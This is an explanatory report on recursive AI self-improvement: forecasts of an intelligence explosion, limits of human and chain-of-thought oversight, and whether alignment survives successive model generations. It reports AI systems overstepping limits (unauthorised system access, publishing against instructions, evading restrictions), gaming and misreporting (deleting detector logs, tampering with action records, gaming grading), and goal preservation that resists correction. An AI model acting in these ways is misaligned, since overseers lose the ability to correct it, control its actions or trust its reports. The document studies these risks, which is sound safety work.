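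Ord shows that progress can only race towards infinity if the time it takes to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A fixed minimum time rules this out, however large the improvement in each round. In the example with r at 1.5, the third doubling takes three months. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, A could not double any faster after that.

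It would still grow 16-fold every year. Ord's limit rules out a mathematical singularity, but not a very fast rise. In a path he thinks is likely, growth speeds up as machines replace people, settles at a much higher steady rate, then levels off as the software approaches some ceiling. The ceiling might come from the chips, the training data or the basic design of neural networks, and could be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord also shows that nobody can tell from a few years of accelerating growth whether it will run away.

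### Is the loop feeding itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating today if a lab stopped adding people and chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much algorithms improve when research effort rises. They put this at about 1.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They put this at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index.

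The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so the second quantity must be above 1/6.5, meaning a one-point rise in the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this measure the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

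The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so 9% may be too high. The 15% depends on the first quantity, which is another ratio of growth rates. The threshold would rise to about 19% if that quantity were 0.83, as for chess, and fall to about 10% if it were 1.5, in which case the loop would already be close to sustaining itself.

This calculation came out in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Davidson has since re-estimated the links in the loop using METR's findings. He now thinks more capable AI adds much more research labour than he had believed, but he has raised his estimates of the other links only slightly. He considers an explosion more likely than before, but writes that "it could still go either way."

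### Does a doubled pace mean researchers are ten times as fast?

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers are about ten times as fast, as if everyone at the company lived through ten days for each day outside. That is more than giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Each of the three steps behind her estimate rests on an assumption that can be varied:

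1. If better methods and more training compute each supplied half of the old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods supplied two-thirds, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. But AI did not cause all of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put its share at a 1.7-fold increase in overall pace, which lowers these figures to 2.4 and about 2.1.
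2. Cotra squares the result because she gives labour and compute for experiments equal weight, which makes 4 to 6 times. If labour has two-thirds of the weight, 3 to 4 times is enough. If it has one-third, the answer is 9 to 14 times.
3. The lab goes on hiring people at about the old rate, so AI alone has to make up for easy ideas running out sooner.

These steps are consistent with 10, but also with 4 and 14. The method also assumes that labour can always partly make up for scarce compute. If it cannot, no increase in labour would have doubled the pace, and something else must explain what METR measured.

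Cotra warns that if the speed-up compounds, a simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Her third step is a reason for caution, because AI has to help more and more just to keep progress from slowing. The value of r is meant to show whether AI can do that with a fixed supply of chips.

### How soon?

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean AI so good that a lab would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

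The forecasters used several methods, most of which point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's assessment was the biggest influence on their forecasts and several of the methods extrapolate data from Anthropic. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer. That is a reason to distrust the model, although it erred by underestimating the acceleration.

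Others also expect rapid progress. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, unless development slows, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030, though he has long argued that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

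The best-known slow forecast comes from Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped write the chess study. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project how likely an intelligence explosion was in the next few years. Kokotajlo said more than 50%, while Erdil said 10–20% over three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He accepts that better AI will use a fixed pool of chips more efficiently, but he doubts that these gains would continue through the many factors of ten needed to fit a decade of progress into six months.

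The history of technology gives this view some support. In fields from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required ever more research effort, and an explosion would have to break that pattern. Because estimates of r are so close to 1, it is reasonable to give an explosion a low probability. But Erdil's estimate is still too high to ignore, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance justifies a serious plan.

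Researchers are also divided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of general ability. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier labs. Lab staff see more of the evidence, but they may be more inclined to believe in what they are building. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

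### Why does speed matter for safety?

If progress became ten times as fast, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Some defences could speed up too, since AI can find and fix software flaws as well as exploit them. But Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. AI could therefore speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines and still leave defenders further behind.

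A faster loop would also give people fewer chances to learn. When models improve gradually, people can discover what goes wrong with a moderately dangerous model before a much more dangerous one exists. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away that opportunity. People would also have less time to check the AI's work, or to agree on a slowdown if they wanted one.

A fast loop would also magnify small leads. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead over the nearest rival would equal two and a half years of present-day progress. That could give one company or country power that no other could check, and tempt rivals to act before it was too late.

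None of this requires an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate over AI safety should centre on one. With r at 0.7, the loop slows down from the first day, but governments would still have less than two years to adapt to changes that would otherwise have taken more than five.

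## Could people oversee a process that runs faster than they do?

Suppose a lab's staff need a month to check whether a new model is safe. At ten times today's pace, the lab's AI systems could make ten months of progress in that time. The lab would have to hold the research back until the staff finished, cut the check short, or let AI do the checking, and a lab in a hurry would not want to wait.

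Conitzer, Chan and colleagues and Anthropic each describe part of an argument that a fast loop could escape human control in this way. Put together, it has five steps:

1. AI produces work faster than people can review it.
2. People start to approve work they don't understand.
3. Because they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill to find faults in it.
4. The lab relies on AI systems to check other AI systems, and these checks miss things.
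5. A fault that nobody has caught then affects everything the AI does, across thousands of copies.

The argument holds even if no AI tries to deceive anyone, though deception would make matters worse. It is not a proof, because a lab could prevent any of the steps it describes. There is good evidence that human review is falling behind and that checks by AI are unreliable, but very little evidence on whether people are losing their skills.

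### More work than people can review

Anthropic's staff already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged into the shared codebase. The company studied past failures of claude.ai, its chat service, and found that this check would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them. That is a real gain, because skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs.

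It may not be enough, though. If a lab produces eight times as much code, with as many bugs per line as before and equally careful human reviewers, the AI reviewer has to catch seven-eighths of the bugs that people miss just to stop failures from becoming more common. If the real increase is only 4.4 times, Kwa's figure after correcting for wordier code, the AI reviewer still has to catch more than three-quarters. Claude is probably a better reviewer now than when Anthropic published the one-third figure in mid-2026. But those bugs were honest mistakes in ordinary software, and they caused failures that people noticed, whereas a subtle flaw in what a new model learns may not make anything crash.

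### Approval without understanding

Reviewers who can't keep up may approve things on trust, like the bail judges in Conitzer's comparison. Those judges at least know their field and use a fairly simple program, while people overseeing recursive self-improvement would have neither advantage.

Conitzer has no data on how often judges defer, but labs could collect their own. A lab could plant known faults in the work it sends for approval and count how many its reviewers find. If the count drops as the AI gets better, the reviewers are approving its work on trust.

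Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. They offer no measurements, and the other evidence is anecdotal. Anthropic published a comment from an employee who had not written any code for about five months, and another whose writer described realising, on days when everything breaks, that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An experienced engineer may still judge code well after years of not writing any, so the bigger worry may be people who join a lab now and never learn by doing the work.

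People who stay closely involved also notice problems that nobody thought to look for. Conitzer points out that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them.

### Reading the model's reasoning

If people can't do all the checking, AI will have to do some of it. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and one of the best methods so far is becoming less effective.

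Leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. This looked very promising in 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, recommended more work on the method but warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) said that reading the reasoning could work far better than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

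In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this kind of monitoring as the company's main bet for checking alignment. He explains that if a lab rewards a model for its results and never grades its reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Similarly, students have no reason to tidy up their rough work if the examiner marks only the answers. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look good.

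Pachocki now finds that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. First, models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to grade many of those messages, so it can no longer cleanly separate the reasoning from what it grades. Second, models are getting better at thinking about and controlling their own reasoning, which could allow them to leave a thought out of what they write. Third, they can do much more without writing any reasoning, and a monitor then has nothing to read.

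Anthropic has seen some of the same changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company has an obvious commercial reason to admit this about its own products, so the decline in how well people can monitor the models' reasoning is probably real.

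The alternative is interpretability, the study of what happens inside the neural network. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how a model works. In December 2026 it described a shift towards tools that could help with safety within 18 months, partly because it worries that written reasoning will become less informative. Some of these tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, even as written reasoning becomes less useful for oversight.

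Pachocki thinks the decline may be reversible. He suggests, among other things, training monitors that see both the written reasoning and the network's internal activity. Even so, he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

### Failures that the tests missed

In mid-2026, OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It had gone through the company's usual safety tests before staff began using it, but it then misbehaved in ways those tests had not captured, as OpenAI described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way past it, whereas earlier models tended to stop.

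One failure happened during AI research, the kind of work that matters most for RSI. The model found a better way to train a small language model and published it on a public website, although staff had told it to report only inside the company. The task also came with general instructions to publish, so the model followed one instruction and broke another. In other cases, each step looked acceptable by itself but nobody would have approved the whole sequence, so reviewing actions one at a time will miss the problem.

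OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole task and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

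This is a good example of oversight working. Only a limited group had access, people were watching, and OpenAI stopped when it found a problem. But OpenAI evaluated its own monitor on a few cases of a kind it already knew about, which is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new kind of failure. The repair also took people's time. In a loop running at ten times today's pace, a lab that paused for a week of repairs would lose what is now ten weeks of progress, so it would feel much more pressure to leave the model running.

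A more serious failure came to light the same month. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in cybersecurity tests acted outside their task and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues add that the agents worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

Anthropic had this problem too, as OpenAI did. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside company had set up the test environment wrongly, which gave the models internet access, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

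These models were taking hacking tests, so the incidents are weaker evidence of how AI would behave during ordinary research. They are better evidence of how widely a fault could spread. A dishonest employee is one person, whose colleagues may notice, but a model's fault may be in every copy, including the copy that checks the others' work. In a self-improving loop, the fault might also pass to the next model.

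### What kind of AI would people be overseeing?

How hard oversight is depends on what the loop produces. Each of the three outcomes Conitzer's working group had in mind would need different safeguards.

For a much stronger version of today's AI, Conitzer suggests improving cybersecurity first, including at the automated laboratories people are now building, which let software act on the physical world. People could still check much of this AI's work, because they can verify a proof or test a software patch without knowing how the AI produced it.

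AI that runs factories and robots would need safeguards beyond secure networks. Conitzer proposes none specifically for this outcome, but people would at least need a way to stop the machines as well as the software. They would also need to understand the AI's plans. That should be possible in principle, since this AI still reasons in terms that people understand, but only if the labs can find out what its actual reasoning is.

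That kind of monitoring would fail if an AI thought in concepts people don't have. Conitzer imagines aliens who can predict the result of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but have no intuition for it, and so never think of the wheel. People might likewise be able to confirm each of an advanced AI's predictions without seeing what it could do with them. In that case, they couldn't give it useful corrections and would have to get its values right beforehand.

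Some people doubt that such an AI is possible, because they believe humans can eventually understand anything. Conitzer is less sure, and even if they are right, a fast loop might not leave people enough time to understand it. He knows of no one who has thought much about which outcome to expect, and he would like a clearer answer before a lab starts recursive self-improvement.

### Christiano's warning

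Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, in November 2026. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and that even a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the odds close to 50% if development goes as fast as possible. In the interview with Patel, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

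According to Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, one of Christiano's reasons is his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He told Patel that fixing this would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

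Christiano also expects that labs would find it hard to stop halfway because their security is too weak. If a lab built a very powerful system and then held it back, somebody might steal the system or the methods behind it and carry on. He doubts that the labs' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong, and outsiders might not notice either. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that a capable AI could recruit human allies and set people with different aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

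The percentages are one expert's judgement, and they depend heavily on how fast AI improves. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, so the 10% suggests roughly a 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion in three years. Someone who accepted both that estimate and the 30% would put the risk of a takeover over those three years at only 3–6%, though even 3% would be a very high risk of losing control of the world. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is about speed.

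### Could people keep up after all?

A lab can build stopping points into the loop, for example by not starting a big training run until its staff have finished checking the last model. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, requiring isolated networks for some automated research, and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads. These measures would give people time, but they can still fail. Requiring staff approval achieves little if staff don't understand what they are approving. The incidents of 2026 happened partly because isolation broke down. A rule that applied only to big training runs would not cover the improvements that labs make to a model afterwards.

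AI can also make people better at oversight. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, rather than the two or three days it would normally take. If tools like this improve as fast as the systems they check, reviewers need not fall further behind. But in that case Claude could quickly test each suspected cause by seeing whether the crashes stopped. Nobody has a similarly quick test for whether a model will behave well when it thinks it isn't being watched. AI might help invent one, which is part of the case for using it in safety research.

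A slower loop would weaken every step of the argument. If research ran at twice today's pace, a month of checking would delay work that now takes two months, which a lab could probably accept. Chan and colleagues note that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, which would also give people more time to respond. But the loop may not slow down on its own, and Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. The best argument he sees for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

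The most hopeful possibility is that newer models will need less watching. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that reliably tries to do the right thing could make up for many gaps in human oversight. OpenAI may be right that Astra is better behaved, but Astra is also harder to monitor, so one of the company's main ways of checking has become less reliable. Gibbs also reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to suit it. Pachocki himself says that being able to check whether alignment methods work is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

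## Would an AI's good behaviour survive in the systems it builds?

A lab that aligned one AI system would have to align each successor too, and people would soon depend on models they had little part in training. In theory, a capable system has a reason to pass on its goals, but no simple way to prove that it has done so. In experiments, AI systems that modify themselves have lost safe behaviours within a few rounds, though a fixed test that the system cannot edit can prevent some of this loss.

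### Why would an AI pass on its goals?

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) makes the classic argument that an AI would try to preserve its goals. A system that pursues a goal will judge any change to itself by that goal. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and someone who wants to make it enjoy burning them. After that change it would destroy what it values now, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. It has the same reason to build successors that share its goals.

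This would be good news if the first system had exactly the goals people intended. If its goals were slightly wrong, it would have just as much reason to preserve the error and to resist anyone who tried to correct it. The argument also covers only what a system would try to do, and a system could try to pass on its goals and fail.

### Löb's obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined whether an AI could be certain that its good behaviour would survive in the systems it builds. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms and rules, that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a smarter successor that also acts only on such proofs. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of things that it cannot. It needs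 a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since both use the same proof system, the AI has to prove that its own proof system never proves anything false.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. For any proof system T that can express basic arithmetic, and any statement P,

if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement. A system that fully trusted its own reasoning, in the sense of proving this reliability for every statement, could therefore prove that 0 = 1. From that contradiction it could prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe, so its proofs would be worthless.

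One workaround is to give the parent a stronger proof system than its successor, with an extra axiom stating that the successor's system is sound. But the successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system. A parent with ten such axioms could start a line of ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before, and the line would then have to stop.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for a line of agents, each building the next, to continue forever without their reasoning power falling below a set level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor". It suggests that restricting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite would be more practical.

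Later work replaced proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements long before it can prove or refute them. This reasoner can trust its future self. Roughly, if it learned its future self would give a statement a probability above 90%, it would give it at least 90% today. It also doesn't expect its future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), though it can take account of those beliefs only with limited precision.

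That is progress on trusting a future self's beliefs, but it leaves most of the inheritance problem unsolved. The guarantees hold only in the long run, which may be very long, and they cover what the reasoner believes, not what it is trying to achieve. The future self is also the same algorithm with more time to think, whereas the successor a lab builds is a new and more capable system. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats building a successor that is smarter than its builder, yet still trustworthy and helpful, as a harder version of the problem.

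*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid this. An agent needs a consistent logic to reason about its successor, but it can't determine from the logic alone whether the successor has the right goals.

### How far does this apply to neural networks?

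Löb's theorem limits only approaches that rely on proof, as the research notes *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* point out. It matters for designs like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But a language model isn't a set of axioms, and labs rely on tests rather than proof, so the theorem does not stop them from training neural networks.

The informal version of the problem still applies, because nobody can predict everything a more capable system will do. Neural networks also add a difficulty that Omohundro's book lover didn't have, because their goals, so far as they have any, aren't written down in one place where a developer could copy them into a new design. An exact copy of a network behaves like the original, but a better successor usually needs new training, which has to instil the good behaviour again.

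### Fifty generations at 99%

If each generation has a probability p of passing its alignment on to the next, and these chances are independent, the probability that alignment survives n generations is p^n. When p is 0.99, that probability is about 0.61 after 50 generations. When p is 0.95, it falls to about 0.36 after 20.

For a 90% chance of surviving 50 generations, p would have to be about 0.998. Nobody could establish that by experience, because 95% confidence would require about 1,400 consecutive handovers without a failure. Fifty generations may also pass quickly. They would take more than eight years if a lab trained a new model every two months, but only ten months at ten times that pace.

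This formula assumes that nobody corrects failures. If p is 0.99 but a test catches 90% of failures before the faulty model builds its successor, the chance that good behaviour survives 50 generations rises from 61% to 95%. If the test catches only half of them, the chance rises to 78%. A moderately good test therefore makes a large difference, provided it keeps working as the models improve.

Failures may also be correlated, because a lab uses much the same methods for each generation. Suppose the lab's method is equally likely to never fail or to fail in 2% of generations. The risk in the first generation is then 1%, but the chance of surviving 50 generations is 68%, compared with 61% if each generation had an independent 1% risk. However, correlation also makes checking less reliable. Two independent tests that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1%, while two tests that miss the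 same faults will together miss the full 10%. An AI that checks its successor may well miss the same faults as the AI that built the successor.

The risk could also change from one generation to the next. If it began at 1% and grew by a tenth each time, the chance of good behaviour surviving 20 generations would be 56%, compared with 82% at a constant 1%. If it halved each time, the total risk would never exceed 2%. The optimistic case for RSI depends on the risk falling in something like this way, because aligned AI gets better at alignment faster than the problem gets harder. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the risk is more likely to grow or shrink, but a small risk per generation is not reassuring by itself.

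### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Labs often train models partly on text written by other models, so faults can spread from one model to another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called "subliminal learning". For example, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". When they trained a "student" model on the teacher's output, which never mentioned cats, the student sometimes developed a preference for cats too.

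A love of cats is harmless, but a lab couldn't filter out a harmful trait by reading the data either, if the data contained no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open Qwen model, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models. A lab that trains each successor from scratch may therefore face less of this risk than one that keeps modifying the same model.

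The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, training all of the model's weights may avoid the problem, but a lab should test that before relying on it.

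### Safety drift in agents that modify themselves

An agent can also lose safe habits by learning from its own experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned, but the model's weights did not change. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. Afterwards, with the saved strategies available, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

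A fall from 99.4% to 54.4% in three rounds means the agent kept about 82% of its refusals per round, which is worse than either rate in the compounding example. The two measures aren't equivalent, because an agent can refuse less often without having acquired bad goals, and nobody was trying to prevent the drift. But the agent was learning to fix software, and nothing in that task obviously taught it to help with attacks.

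Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in models that train on tasks they set themselves. They tested two small models every ten steps over 200 training steps, and safety fell gradually, with no single update causing the decline. In another experiment, they gave leading models records of which past actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, the models repeated those actions against the interests of the user or the business. One customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, because refunds had earned good ratings.

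Drift of this kind can make an agent more or less safe. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which memories of completed tasks made a web agent less safe. Memories of refusals made it safer, but also made it turn down legitimate requests. An agent's safety therefore depends heavily on what it remembers, which developers can partly control.

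The survey also describes the best demonstration so far of a fault passing to successors. Roesner and Kohno worked with Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both the agent that performs tasks and the procedure that improves it. They planted tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had signed. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. Further rounds of improvement on clean tasks did not remove it, but it disappeared when the researchers used a benchmark that explicitly penalised the flaw.

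This is good evidence that faults can persist after their source is gone, and that correction between generations works when the test measures the right thing. It also shows why a lab can't count on ordinary progress to remove old faults, because nothing pushes the system to remove a fault that doesn't lower the score.

Nobody has tracked safety across anything close to 50 generations of capable models. Pu and colleagues compare experiments that include one with 15 self-edits, one with two training cycles and one with 100 search steps. They add that studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure have focused on capability gains.

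### Evolutionary Safety

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use the term "Evolutionary Safety" for the study of whether safety survives when AI systems build on their own improvements. They compare two coding agents that make the same mistake of bypassing a permission check to finish a task. The first forgets the trick, but the second passes it on. It saves the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again, and a later model trains on the results.

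They identify six ways in which such problems appear, which can overlap:

- **Intent drift:** the system's priorities move away from what people wanted. A research agent might come to prefer publishable findings to careful replication.
- **Error accumulation:** later work builds on an earlier mistake, such as a wrong summary that becomes the basis of a skill.
- **Experience contamination:** false, biased or hostile material enters the system's memory.
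- **Safety erosion:** a safeguard weakens while performance improves, as happened with the coding agent's refusals.
- **Evaluator drift and distorted selection:** the standard for accepting updates changes, or was biased from the start.
- **Inheritance:** an unsafe tendency reaches successors or other systems, as the certificate instruction did.

The taxonomy also separates five places where lasting changes can occur: the agent's memory and tools, the model's weights, the feedback and evaluation, the hardware and basic software, and the improvement procedure itself. Changes to the improvement procedure can do the most damage because a weakened approval process affects every later update, whereas an unsafe skill affects only the tasks that use it.

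The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that RSI will go wrong, because many of the studies it draws on do not show risks accumulating under RSI, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest a simple way to measure how much risk is added by the way updates are selected. Suppose a system proposes two updates, one of which leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%. Choosing at random would give an average of 20%, so an evaluator that always picks the riskier update because it completes more tasks adds ten percentage points of risk. To detect this, a lab has to keep and test the rejected updates as well as the accepted ones.

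### Why the test should be out of the system's reach

A system that can edit its own safeguards can pass a test by weakening it, even without intending to deceive. Pu and colleagues describe two examples. Researchers were trying to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, from making false claims about its use of tools. One version removed the logs that a hidden detector relied on, without fixing the false claims. In another project, an evaluator developed alongside the skills it judged. When researchers removed the fixed reference points, the evaluator approved nearly every report.

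In the first example, hiding the detector wasn't enough because the system could still change the evidence the detector used. So a lab must protect the logs, the test data and the power to approve updates, as well as the scoring program. Gong and colleagues conclude that an authority that the update cannot modify or replace must approve any changes to evaluators or update procedures. Logicians considered a similar restriction on rewriting code in 2013, in response to Löb's obstacle.

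A fixed test has weaknesses too. In some experiments, models trained against a lie detector learned to evade it. A test can also become outdated as new kinds of failure appear. Anyone who revises it should keep the old version and run both on saved models, to tell whether a change in results comes from the system or the test.

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a system's own assessment of its work. They observe that demonstrated improvements follow the same order. No proof checker exists for good behaviour, so even a well-protected safety test is weaker than the tests that drive progress in mathematics and coding.

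### What ReSI's fixed gate achieved

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a self-improvement loop to make models safer. In each round, automated attackers look for requests that get harmful answers from the current model, and an AI research agent tries different ways of retraining it. Under fixed criteria, a new version passes only if it is safer than the current model and no more than a set amount worse than the original model at following instructions and answering harmless requests. If no version passes, the loop stops and keeps the last accepted model.

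Comparing each new model with the original stops small losses from adding up. If each round could lose two points against the round before, ten rounds could lose 20. If the two-point limit is measured from the original instead, the total loss can't exceed two points.

The researchers tried this on four open models, repeating the process until no further version passed. One model had one accepted round, two had two, and one had three. The average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack method not used in training, fell from 86% to 31%. Among the four leading models they tested for comparison, the lowest rate was 57%, for GPT-5.6-Luna.

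This is encouraging evidence that safety can improve over successive rounds, including against unfamiliar attacks. But the scores of one model, Ministral, fell from 71% to 66% on a test of scientific reasoning and from 73% to 70% on a test of general knowledge. The gate didn't measure either ability, so it could not prevent these losses.

The experiment also tests a much easier case than full RSI. The loop ran for at most three rounds, its goal was to improve safety rather than capability, and the research agent, GPT-4o, was not building its own successor. Zheng and colleagues suggest letting the system update its refinement methods in future work. That would be a better test of RSI, and would make preventing the system from editing the gate even more important.

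### Might an AI refuse to build its successor?

If passing on goals is so difficult, an AI might decide not to build a successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2023) argues that an improved AI would threaten the original the way smarter-than-human AI threatens people. An AI that cared about its goals, but could not be sure its successor would share them, would have a good reason not to build one.

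An AI might plan to improve itself in small steps and go back if its values began to change. Salib replies that the changed system would not go back, because it would want to keep its new values. The AI might be able to predict the change just before it happened, but probably only if it had already solved interpretability.

The argument depends on the order in which abilities appear. Salib told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the danger is somewhat lower if AI can recognise the risk of self-improvement before it can improve itself. If it learns to build better AI first, it may see no reason to hesitate.

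Even an AI that understood the risk could accept many improvements safely. Running faster or on more chips need not change its goals, and efficiency gains are among the main possible drivers of an intelligence explosion. An AI with a very simple goal might also find it easier to confirm that its successor shared that goal, so the risk would do least to deter some of the most dangerous systems. Even if 99 out of 100 systems refused to improve themselves, the remaining one could still go ahead.

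The most serious objection is that the AI doesn't decide whether to build a successor. Models already help build their successors because labs tell them to, and a lab could retrain or replace a model that refused. A model that openly refused because it couldn't vouch for its successor would at least give people a useful warning. One that hid its reluctance might deliberately do the research badly, or train the successor to share its goals instead of the ones the lab intended.

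## Could AI systems do the safety research themselves?

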